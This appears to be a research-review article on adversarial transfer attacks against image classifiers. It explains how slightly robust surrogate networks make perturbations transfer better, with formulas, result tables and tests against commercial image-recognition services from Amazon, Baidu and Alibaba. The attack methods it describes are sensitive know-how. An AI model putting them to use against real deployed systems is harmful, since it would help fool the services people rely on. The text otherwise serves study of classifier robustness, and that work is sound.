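# Robust surrogate models and perceptually aligned perturbations in adversarial transfer

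## Surrogate models, robust training and the terms used

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture's pixels, found by optimisation, that makes the classifier choose a wrong class while a person still sees the same picture. A perturbation computed on one network, the surrogate model, often also fools a second network, the target model, that was not used to compute it. Researchers call this transfer.

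How well a perturbation transfers depends on the surrogate's training. Engineers can train a network to resist perturbations up to a chosen size. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found that a little of this training makes a network a much better surrogate against ordinary targets, but that the gain disappears with too much of it. Networks that resist large perturbations are also difficult targets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) confirmed on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that they block perturbations from ordinary surrogates, though perturbations from other robust networks fool them surprisingly often. The rise in transfer at low robustness is harder to account for than the fall at high robustness, which has a fairly natural explanation.

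### Adversarial examples and transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image $x$ made of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong class $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n .$$

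The L2 norm $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An approximate solver found such a change, hardly visible, for every image tried. The altered images were then tested on other networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbations computed on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors. Perturbations also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so they are hard to attribute to the particulars of a single training run.

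This formulation is a targeted attack, because it fixes the wrong class in advance. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Suppose $F$ is the surrogate, $G$ is the target model, $y$ is the true class and $\delta$ is the perturbation. An untargeted perturbation transfers if $G(x+\delta) \neq y$. A targeted one transfers only if $G(x+\delta)=t$, where $t$ is the class the attacker chose when attacking $F$. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 classes and a targeted attack with only one, so targeted success rates are usually lower. They are also more informative. Springer and colleagues argue that when a targeted perturbation transfers, the two networks probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way, whereas an untargeted error might come from mere disruption.

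Surrogates were first used to attack models whose internals the attacker could not see. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained a "substitute" on such a model's outputs, then computed perturbations on the substitute. With 800 queries, they reached a 96.19% misclassification rate on a commercial Amazon system. Terms still vary between papers. Springer and colleagues write "source" and "destination" for surrogate and target, while *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, uses "surrogate" and divides the targets into "standardly trained models" and defences.

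Most perturbations now come from the network's gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step version, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The loss $L$ is large when the network with parameters $\theta$ gives the true class a low probability. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ points in the direction of steepest increase, and the sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each component. Every pixel value therefore moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, the limit on the perturbation's L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses linearity to explain why such small changes are enough. If a unit computes $w \cdot x$, the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ raises its output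 by $\varepsilon a n$, where $a$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each one stays at $\varepsilon$.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each round computes

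$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves an image that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. A targeted attack steps downhill instead, on the loss for the target class. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from up to 100,000 random points around an image. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, and on that evidence they treated the method as about the strongest attack that gradients alone allow.

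### Adversarial training

The same attack serves as a training tool. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If $S$ contains every perturbation up to some norm, that norm is the training radius. At radius zero, there is nothing to maximise over, and training produces a standard model.

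Much of the ImageNet evidence comes from one family of networks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained several architectures, including the widely used convolutional network ResNet-50, at nine L2 radii from 0.01 to 5 and five L-infinity radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. "Transfer" in the title means transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task, not the transfer of perturbations. Springer and colleagues took their surrogates from the models released with this paper. Springer and colleagues call a network slightly robust if its L2 radius is roughly 0.03 to 1. Networks with a radius of 3 or more are strongly robust. The boundaries are conventional, but the two groups differ in how much accuracy they lose on clean images. ResNet-50 loses about one percentage point at radius 0.1 and thirteen at radius 3.

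Goodfellow and colleagues found early evidence that perturbations transfer unequally between standard and robust networks. They trained an MNIST network on one-step perturbations, which cut its error on such perturbations from 89.4% to 17.9%. Perturbations made on the standard network caused a 19.6% error rate in the robust one, while those made on the robust network caused a 40.9% error rate in the standard one. The comparison covers only two networks, so it does not show how transfer changes as the training radius grows.

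### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The most influential explanation of transfer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. For simplicity they take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

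$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho .$$

It is a robust feature, or $\gamma$-robustly useful for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps on clean images, but an attacker can perturb them so that it correlates negatively with the correct label. In a deep network, the features are the activations of the penultimate layer, which a final linear layer combines in a weighted sum. Unlike standard training, adversarial training favors robust features over equally useful non-robust ones.

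Whether a feature is robust depends on the set of allowed perturbations, as a linear feature shows. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$ be a centred feature with usefulness $\rho$, and let the attacker perturb each image by up to $\varepsilon$ in L2 norm. The worst perturbation lowers $y \cdot f$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ on every image, so the left side of the second condition equals $\rho - \varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The feature stops being robust at $\varepsilon = \rho/\|w\|_2$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\|w\|_2 = 1$, it is robust at a training radius of 0.1 and non-robust at a radius of 3. The term "robust feature" is therefore incomplete without a perturbation size, and a slightly robust network may keep many features that a strongly robust one cannot.

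Ilyas and colleagues use these definitions to explain transfer. Brittle features are properties of the data, so two networks that learn from similar data will probably pick up similar ones, and a perturbation that flips them in the first network will flip them in the second. Their evidence comes partly from networks that learned to classify from perturbations alone. This account explains two parts of the pattern well. A strongly robust target resists perturbations from a standard surrogate because it makes little use of the features they alter. Transfer also falls when the surrogate is strongly robust, because it makes little use of the brittle features that standard targets depend on, so attacking it leaves those features mostly unchanged.

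As it stands, this explanation does not predict the rise in transfer. A slightly robust surrogate has presumably lost some brittle features too, yet its perturbations transfer better than a standard model's. Perhaps the most brittle features are the ones standard models share least, so losing them does not reduce transfer. Or the gain may have little to do with which features a network uses and come from its gradients, if training makes them smoother and so more like those of other networks. Both could be true, and telling them apart requires evidence about representations and gradients as well as success rates.

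Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, by the formulas, adding a useless brittle feature to a robust useful one can yield a "useful, non-robust" feature, even though everything useful in it is robust. They argue that their experiments rule this out as the whole explanation. They also cite adversarial examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that exploit no non-robust features, so they claim only that transfer can arise from shared brittle features. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, question how separate robust and non-robust features are. They propose that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of patterns people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

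People can sometimes see what a robust network responds to. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) says a network has perceptually aligned gradients if repeated steps along the gradient of a class's score add features that people recognise as belonging to that class. With a standard network, the same procedure would add what looks like noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) uses the term differently, to mean that the gradient itself highlights the parts of an image that matter to a person.

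### Training radius and attack budget

Papers tend to use $\varepsilon$ for both the training radius, which belongs to a model, and the attack budget, which is the largest perturbation an experiment allows. The two are easy to confuse and are often measured in different norms. For example, Springer and colleagues use surrogates with L2 training radii between 0 and 5, but their attack budget is 16/255 in L-infinity, so no pixel value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

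To compare them, count the values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has $n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ of them. If every value moves by the full budget, then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{n} = \frac{16}{255} \times 388.0 \approx 24.3 .$$

The table sets this figure against the training radii of ResNet-50, with the clean accuracies that Salman and colleagues report.

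| L2 training radius | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images | Largest L2 norm within 16/255, as a multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.80% | – |
| 0.1 | 74.78% | 243 |
| 1 | 70.43% | 24 |
| 3 | 62.83% | 8.1 |
| 5 | 56.13% | 4.9 |

A perturbation with an L2 norm of 3, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 2/255. With a norm of 0.1, the change is less than a tenth of 1/255, which is too small to store in an ordinary image file.

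The norm of 24.3 is a maximum, and real perturbations fall somewhat short of it because not every value ends at the limit. Even at half the budget on every value, the norm is 12, four times the radius of the strongly robust model in the fourth row. A more serious limitation of the comparison is that the two norms allow different shapes of change. An L2 radius of 3 lets an attacker switch nine values from 0 to 1, which a budget of 16/255 forbids. For a linear feature, the L-infinity budget does as much damage as an L2 perturbation of norm 24.3 if the weight is spread evenly over all pixels, but no more than one of norm 0.06 if all the weight is on one pixel value. The multiples in the table therefore apply to diffuse patterns and overstate the attack on concentrated ones.

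A "robust" model in these experiments typically faces perturbations much larger than those it was trained on. A slightly robust surrogate offers little protection against perturbations this large, so an attacker can easily compute one on it. Springer and colleagues note that perturbations from standard surrogates failed to transfer to strongly robust targets, trained at radius 3, although the perturbations were larger than that radius. The training objective does not guarantee robustness at such distances, so the resistance must come from what the target learned.

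The budget also restricts what a perturbation can look like. Kaur and colleagues produced images that resemble the target class using perturbations with an L2 norm of 40, about 1.6 times the maximum that 16/255 allows at this image size. Perturbations in a transfer attack with this budget are therefore well below the size at which they showed this resemblance.

Other studies use other perturbation sizes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests transfer between standard and robust models at 4/255, which on a 224-pixel image permits an L2 norm of about 6, twice a training radius of 3. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, even 16/255 permits no more than 3.5, so a radius that is small on ImageNet may be substantial there. The choice of models also matters. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025)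 ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, drew one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the other defended models. Surrogate robustness did not track transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 across nine attacks. Ten surrogates is a small sample, and a linear correlation can miss a rise followed by a fall. But the result is a reason not to assume that a pattern found between standard and robust models holds in a population where every model has a defence.

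Success rates, like budgets, need careful comparison across papers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* counts only images that every model classified correctly before the attack, whereas Springer and colleagues include images that the target already misclassified and plot the error rate before the attack as a baseline. The difference is large for untargeted attacks because a ResNet-50 of radius 3 misclassifies 37% of clean ImageNet images.

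## Experiments that vary the surrogate's robustness

To test how a surrogate's robustness affects transfer, researchers adversarially train one architecture at several perturbation radii, run the same attack on each version, and count how often the perturbed images fool a fixed set of targets. Springer and colleagues did this on ImageNet in 2021, and their results are the main evidence that transfer first rises and then falls as the surrogate becomes more robust. Results from later experiments with other datasets, other attacks and a different training norm agree more on this pattern than on how much robustness maximizes transfer.

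### The 2021 sweep on ImageNet

Springer and colleagues used ten ResNet-50 networks released by Salman and colleagues: one standard model and nine with L2 training radii of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. They picked 1,000 validation images, one per class, and randomly assigned each image a target class other than its own, using each class as the target once. For each surrogate, they computed one perturbation per image, with a budget of 16/255 and 300 gradient steps.

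The attack was projected gradient descent with three additions. Each step randomly rescaled and cropped the image before taking the gradient, blurred the gradient slightly, and carried over momentum from earlier steps. These additions keep the perturbation from overfitting to one network. The attack used the same settings for all ten surrogates, so differences in success come from the surrogates.

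The targets were convolutional networks, such as VGG16 and DenseNet121, and transformers, such as ViT. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, while transformers cut it into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. One of the transformers, OpenAI's CLIP, was trained to match photographs with their captions, not to predict ImageNet labels. It classifies an image by finding the class name whose encoding is closest to the image's.

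The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 images that each target assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Target model | Surrogate radius 0 | Surrogate radius 0.1 | Surrogate radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 (convolutional) | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

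Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 surrogate made the closely related ResNet50V2 predict the chosen class for only about one image in seven. With a surrogate trained at a radius of 0.1, the rate rose to almost two in three. DenseNet121 was the only convolutional target with little room for improvement, because perturbations from a standard surrogate already transferred to it well. Against CLIP, a standard surrogate succeeded on 4 images in 1,000, while a slightly robust one, trained at a radius of 1, succeeded on 267.

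Success peaked at a radius of about 0.1 for every convolutional target and at a larger radius for transformers. The difference between radius 0.1 and radius 1 is far too large to be chance against CLIP, but it is only 2.6 percentage points against ViT. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on a rate near one third is about 1.5 points, so the ViT figures are compatible with a plateau between the two radii.

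### Why the best radius depends on the target

Springer and colleagues conjecture that the fall occurs because, as the training radius grows, the surrogate stops using many of the non-robust features that standard targets use. Attacks on the surrogate would then leave those features unchanged.

The linear feature from the previous section makes the conjecture more definite. Its breaking point is the perturbation size at which it stops being robust, $\varepsilon^{*} = \rho/\|w\|_2$. Training at radius $r$ encourages the network to drop features with $\varepsilon^{*} < r$ and keep those with larger breaking points. A surrogate trained at radius 0.1 has dropped only the most fragile features, and the table suggests that losing them does not harm transfer. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 1 removes the features with breaking points between those values. If the conjecture is right, DenseNet121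 relies heavily on these features, since success against it drops by 17 points. CLIP apparently relies on them less, since success against it more than doubles.

This would also explain why the best radius is larger for transformer targets. Targeted attacks made with standard convolutional surrogates hardly transfer to transformers, and Springer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network have learned largely different features. The features they do share are then likely to be coarser and harder to disturb. Raising the radius strips the surrogate of brittle features that only convolutional networks use, so more of the attack's limited budget goes into features the transformer also uses. The gain continues until training starts to remove the shared features too. It ends sooner for a convolutional target, which shares some of the brittle features with the surrogate.

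*Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), a workshop version of the work, proposes a bolder hypothesis that slightly robust networks have "universal" features, which tend to overlap with those of every other network trained on the same data. If so, researchers could learn something about all standard models by studying one slightly robust model. The success rates fit this hypothesis in one respect, since a single surrogate of radius 0.1 improved transfer to all the targets, including those that a standard surrogate could barely affect. But the 11.2% success rate against CLIP suggests that the overlap is far from complete. All the surrogates also had the same architecture, so the sweep doesn't show whether a slightly robust network of another design would share features as widely.

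Another weakness of the conjecture about ignored features is that it was proposed after the curve it explains had been observed. But it makes two predictions that cannot be checked using success rates against standard targets. Representations induced on a slightly robust surrogate should carry over to targets better than those induced on a standard or strongly robust one, and transfer to strongly robust targets should keep rising at radii where transfer to standard targets has started to fall. Springer and colleagues tested both and report results in the expected direction.

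### The attack's loss moves the peak

The figures in the table come from an attack with the logit loss, which simply raises the target class's score $z_t$, the raw output before the network converts scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, behaves differently. If $p_j$ is the probability the surrogate gives to class $j$, the gradient of cross-entropy for the target class $t$ is

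$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j \big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_t\big).$$

A targeted attack moves against this gradient. It raises the target's score relative to the other classes, giving the most weight to those to which the surrogate still assigns the most probability. Once the surrogate is confident in the target class, all of these weights are tiny. Sign-based steps do not depend on the gradient's overall size, so the attack keeps moving, but its direction now depends on whichever other classes still have the most probability, and these may well be specific to the surrogate. The logit loss has no such weights, and it keeps raising the target class's logit over 300 steps.

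Springer and colleagues ran both losses at three radii, together with a third that combines a distance in curved space, the Poincaré distance, with a term that pushes the image away from its true class. Averaging their results over the eight convolutional targets gives these success rates:

| Loss | Radius 0 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.8% | 53.5% | 61.2% |
| Poincaré distance with triplet term | 23.2% | 57.7% | 51.7% |
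| Logit | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |

On a standard surrogate, the logit loss was more than three times as successful as cross-entropy. The surrogate made an even larger difference. Plain cross-entropy on a surrogate of radius 0.1 did better than the logit loss on a standard one against all ten targets with reported figures. Cross-entropy on a slightly robust surrogate also beat the published results of an attack that trains extra models for each target class, on all three targets where the two can be compared.

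The averages also show that the best training radius depends on the combination of surrogate and attack, a point the original discussion does not dwell on. With the logit loss, radius 0.1 was better than radius 1 against every convolutional target, but with cross-entropy, radius 1 was better against six of the eight. The finding that 0.1 is best therefore applies to one combination.

If ignored features were the only cause, transfer should start to fall at about the same radius for each loss, because a surrogate of radius 1 uses its features in the same way whichever loss the attacker chooses. Instead, the fall starts at different radii. Ignored features may still reduce transfer under cross-entropy, with some other benefit of robust training outweighing the effect up to a larger radius. For example, a less confident surrogate would keep the weights in the formula above from collapsing. Robust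 networks do tend to be less confident, but the sweep did not measure whether this is the reason.

The size of the effect also depends on the loss. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.1 multiplied average success by about four under cross-entropy and by 1.7 under the logit loss. A better loss may therefore provide some of the same benefit as slight robustness.

### Untargeted attacks, larger radii and smaller images

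In supplementary experiments, Springer and colleagues scored the same ImageNet perturbations as untargeted attacks. Making the surrogate slightly robust again improved transfer to every convolutional target. However, the perturbations were still optimised towards a particular class, and perturbations optimised only to lower the true class's score could behave differently.

The supplement also extends the sweep to radii of 3 and 5, where success continues to fall under both targeted and untargeted scoring. A radius of 1 still counts as only slightly robust by the definition used here, so without the two largest radii the sweep would show a peak and the start of a decline but would provide little evidence about strongly robust surrogates.

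For CIFAR-10, Springer and colleagues trained their own surrogates and adapted most of the targets from networks trained on ImageNet. Adversarial examples from slightly robust surrogates transferred better in both kinds of attack, but the improvement was smaller than on ImageNet.

An earlier sweep gave similar results. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, which proposed the link between non-robust features and fragments of recognisable patterns, Springer and colleagues used transfer to test whether robust features are common to many networks and brittle ones are more idiosyncratic. If so, attacks on robust features should transfer more widely. They trained CIFAR-10 surrogates at a range of small radii and attacked them with ordinary projected gradient descent, without random rescaling or momentum, limiting perturbations to an L2 norm of 2. Targeted perturbations from a standard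 surrogate were largely ineffective on other architectures, but success rose sharply with surrogates trained at a radius near 1/16. Untargeted transfer also peaked near 1/16, but the gain was slight and disappeared at radii above 1/8.

The same experiment on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and images 64 pixels wide, gave similar results with a smaller ResNet-20 surrogate. On both datasets, clean accuracy fell as the radius increased.

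The peak at 1/16 looks close to the ImageNet peak at 0.1, but the images differ greatly in size. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. Spread evenly, an L2 norm of 1/16 changes each by

$$\frac{1/16}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.0011,$$

or roughly 0.3 on the scale of 0 to 255. On a 224-pixel ImageNet image, a norm of 0.1 changes each value by about 0.07 on the same scale. Measured per pixel, then, the CIFAR-10 surrogates peaked at around four times the ImageNet radius. Neither way of measuring gives a universal best dose, and a radius that works on one dataset is at most a starting point for another.

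### The replication on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette

The ImageNet sweep used one network at each radius. Networks trained with identical settings but different random starting weights can differ as surrogates, and one network per radius can't show by how much. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained three networks at every radius. Their surrogates were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The ImageNette surrogates started from ImageNet-pretrained weights. They attacked with projected gradient descent and counted a success only when both surrogate and target had classified the clean image correctly.

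Success rose with small training radii and fell with large ones on both datasets. The next table compares a standard surrogate with an adversarially trained one against two targets on ImageNette.

| Attack and budget | VGG16, standard surrogate | VGG16, adversarially trained surrogate | MobileNetV2, standard surrogate | MobileNetV2, adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 11.2% | 14.7% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
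| Untargeted, 8/255 | 28.7% | 52.1% | 18.3% | 59.3% |
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 61.7% | 96.5% | 49.3% | 97.5% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Targeted, 8/255 | 10.4% | 22.5% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 33.6% | 84.7% | 19.5% | 88.3% |

With the adversarially trained surrogate, untargeted attacks at 16/255 succeeded on almost every image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that this permissive setting can overestimate how well an attack transfers, and it uses targeted attacks at the same budget as a check. The gain was also large for targeted attacks, whose success against MobileNetV2 rose from about one image in five to nearly nine in ten. However, ImageNette has only ten classes, so reaching a chosen class is easier than in the 1,000-class sweep.

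The advantage of adversarially trained surrogates shrinks with a smaller attack budget and nearly disappears in targeted attacks at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 it sometimes reverses. Untargeted attacks on DenseNet121 at 4/255 succeeded 70.7% of the time with standard surrogates and 65.3% with adversarially trained ones. Whether a given amount of robustness helps therefore depends on the attack budget as well as the target and the loss. Zhang and colleagues note that the best radius varies with dataset and budget.

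The three training runs also show how much results vary between runs. On ImageNette at 16/255, the spread in untargeted success from adversarially trained surrogates was at most 1.5 percentage points. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, it reached almost 8 points. Variation of that size is too small to account for the rise from 15% to 65% that Springer and colleagues saw on ResNet50V2, but it could easily obscure the exact position of a peak or produce small differences between neighbouring radii. Measuring the spread for the ImageNet surrogates would require training several at each radius.

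Laboratory targets usually share their training data with the surrogate, which might make transfer unusually easy. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested their ImageNette perturbations on image-recognition services from Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, whose networks and data outsiders cannot inspect. In untargeted attacks at 16/255 on Alibaba's service, a standard surrogate succeeded on 52.2% of images, a surrogate of radius 1 on 82.6%, and one of radius 5 on 60.0%. The rates were 13.4%, 24.0% and 16.0% on Amazon's service, and 53.8%, 60.4% and 53.4% on Baidu's, so the surrogate of radius 1 did best on all three. These results contradict an earlier finding by Mao and colleagues that adversarial training of the surrogate did not correlate strongly with success on commercial systems.

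Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the right-hand side of the curve. The surrogate of radius 5 did better than the standard one on two of the three services at 16/255, but worse on all three at 8/255. Strong robustness was therefore a weak advantage over a standard surrogate in some of these comparisons and a clear handicap in others, but radius 5 was worse than radius 1 in all of them.

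### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Slightly robust surrogates have since become common in research on targeted transfer. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) calls their use an accepted way to produce transferable perturbations. It tests a method that attacks parts of an image as well as the whole, using slightly robust ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 surrogates (L2 radius 0.01). Against Swin, a transformer, the new method raised the success rate of the established logit attack from 23.2% to 41.6% with the ResNet-50 surrogate, and from 13.1% to 25.7% with the ResNet-18 surrogate. The gains from a better attack and a slightly robust surrogate can thus combine. The experiment uses only one radius, a tenth of the 2021 peak for convolutional targets, so it doesn't show how transfer changes with the surrogate's robustness.

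In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) vary the radius of the L-infinity perturbations used to train their surrogates, whereas all the earlier sweeps used L2. In a controlled sweep with a simple momentum attack, they report the same peak at low robustness. This is a useful check because a rise seen only after L2 training might have been specific to that norm.

They also compared individual ImageNet surrogates in untargeted attacks at 16/255 on four standard targets, two convolutional networks and two transformers. The average success rate was 43.9% with a standard ResNet-50 and 82.1% with a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues trained at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. On a 224-pixel image, that radius allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3, but it excludes the concentrated changes that an L2 radius of 3 permits. Training at 2/255 is therefore an easier task than training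 at an L2 radius of 3, so the 82.1% result does not conflict with the fall that Springer and colleagues found.

Jiang and Chen were mainly interested in the random rescaling used in many transfer attacks. On ImageNet, applying it at every step raised attack success by 14.9 points with the standard surrogate and lowered it by 9.9 and 7.5 points with two robust surrogates. On CIFAR-100 the effect was close to zero. Their candidate explanation, which they don't claim to have established, is that rescaling averages out noise in a standard network's gradient, while a robust network's gradient has little noise to remove.

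This result matters for the 2021 sweep, whose attack included random rescaling for every surrogate. If it also holds for L2-trained networks and targeted attacks, rescaling improved transfer from the standard surrogate but not from the more robust ones. The 2021 figures would then understate the rise and exaggerate the fall, and the true peak could lie at a larger radius. Rescaling alone cannot explain the rise and fall, because Zhang and colleagues found both with plain projected gradient descent, and Jiang and Chen found the low-robustness peak with an attack that used momentum but no rescaling.

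### What else changes with the radius

In a sweep, the researcher sets the surrogate's training radius. If nothing else differs between surrogates, a systematic change in transfer must ultimately come from the radius. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no correlation between surrogate robustness and transfer, but it compared ready-made defences that could also differ in architecture, training data and method. Any of these differences might hide an effect of robustness. Because every model had a defence, the comparison also left out the step from a standard model to a slightly robust one, where the sweeps find the largest gain in transfer.

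Measuring how transfer varies with the training radius does not identify the mechanism, because changing the radius simultaneously changes the surrogate's clean accuracy, the smoothness of its loss and the features it learns. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, for instance, smoothness and the similarity of the surrogate's gradients to the target's both changed with the radius, in directions that should have opposite effects on transfer.

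Accuracy is the easiest of these to rule out as the cause of the rise, because a surrogate of radius 0.1 is slightly less accurate than a standard one, yet its perturbations transfer better. Zhang and colleagues also found that, across surrogates trained in many different ways, the correlation between clean accuracy and transfer was between −0.26 and 0.29 for each combination of target and budget. However, they had deliberately kept their surrogates fairly accurate. The strongly robust ImageNet networks lost far more accuracy, and some of the fall in transfer could be because they learned the task less well. This explanation is hard to separate from the conjecture about ignored features, since a network can become less accurate by giving up useful features.

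Separating the effects of smoothness and features requires surrogates in which one changes while the other stays roughly fixed. Varying the training radius does not produce such surrogates.

Another limit is that the 2021 and 2023 sweeps used only residual networks as surrogates. On ImageNet, Springer and colleagues used only ResNet-50, because training many robust networks was too expensive. This leaves two possible explanations for why transfer to transformers peaks at a larger radius. Transformers may depend on more robust features than convolutional networks do, in which case any surrogate would need a larger radius to attack them well. Or the peak may shift to a larger radius whenever the surrogate and target belong to different families. A sweep with transformer surrogates would distinguish the two, because under the second explanation convolutional targets should then need the larger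 radius.

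## Attacks on strongly robust targets

Springer and colleagues also tested the 1,000 targeted perturbations from each ResNet-50 surrogate on robust ImageNet networks trained with an L2 radius of 3. Perturbations from the standard surrogate did not transfer, but success rose substantially as the surrogate's training radius increased. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

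As surrogates became more robust between radii of 0.1 and 1, the same perturbations became less effective against standard convolutional targets and more effective against robust ones. A general weakening of the perturbations therefore does not explain the fall in transfer to standard targets.

The standard surrogate failed even though the attack budget allows perturbations up to eight times the targets' training radius. A perturbation that large can still do little harm if most of it lies in directions the target does not use. Take two linear features, $f_1 = w_1 \cdot x$ and $f_2 = w_2 \cdot x$, each with usefulness 0.5 and with weight vectors at right angles. Let $\|w_1\|_2 = 1$ and $\|w_2\|_2 = 0.1$, so that $f_1$ stops being robust at a perturbation size of 0.5 and $f_2$ at a size of 5. A standard surrogate adds the two together. The most damaging perturbation of norm 12 then lowers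 $y \cdot f_2$ by

$$12 \times \frac{\|w_2\|_2^2}{\sqrt{\|w_1\|_2^2 + \|w_2\|_2^2}} = 12 \times \frac{0.01}{1.005} \approx 0.12 .$$

A target trained at radius 3 relies on $f_2$ alone. The correlation of $f_2$ with the label drops only from 0.5 to 0.38. If the surrogate also relied on $f_2$ alone, the whole perturbation would point along $w_2$ and lower $y \cdot f_2$ by $12 \times 0.1 = 1.2$, more than enough to reverse the correlation. In this example, the attack improves because the surrogate no longer uses the brittle feature, which took up nearly all of the budget.

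The 2021 test does not show how general the effect is. The robust targets and the surrogates both came from the networks that Salman and colleagues released, so they shared a training recipe as well as robustness.

### Robust and standard models in both roles

*Defense That Attacks* compares all four combinations of robust and standard surrogates and targets on ImageNet. The researchers adversarially trained 36 architectures and obtained a standard version of each. The main comparison uses both versions of four small surrogates (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the transformer ViT-Tiny) and eight larger targets. They ran untargeted attacks at 16/255 on 2,000 images with momentum integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness.

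Each row of the table averages 32 surrogate-target pairs. The clean accuracies are means of the published figures for the eight targets, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
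| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |

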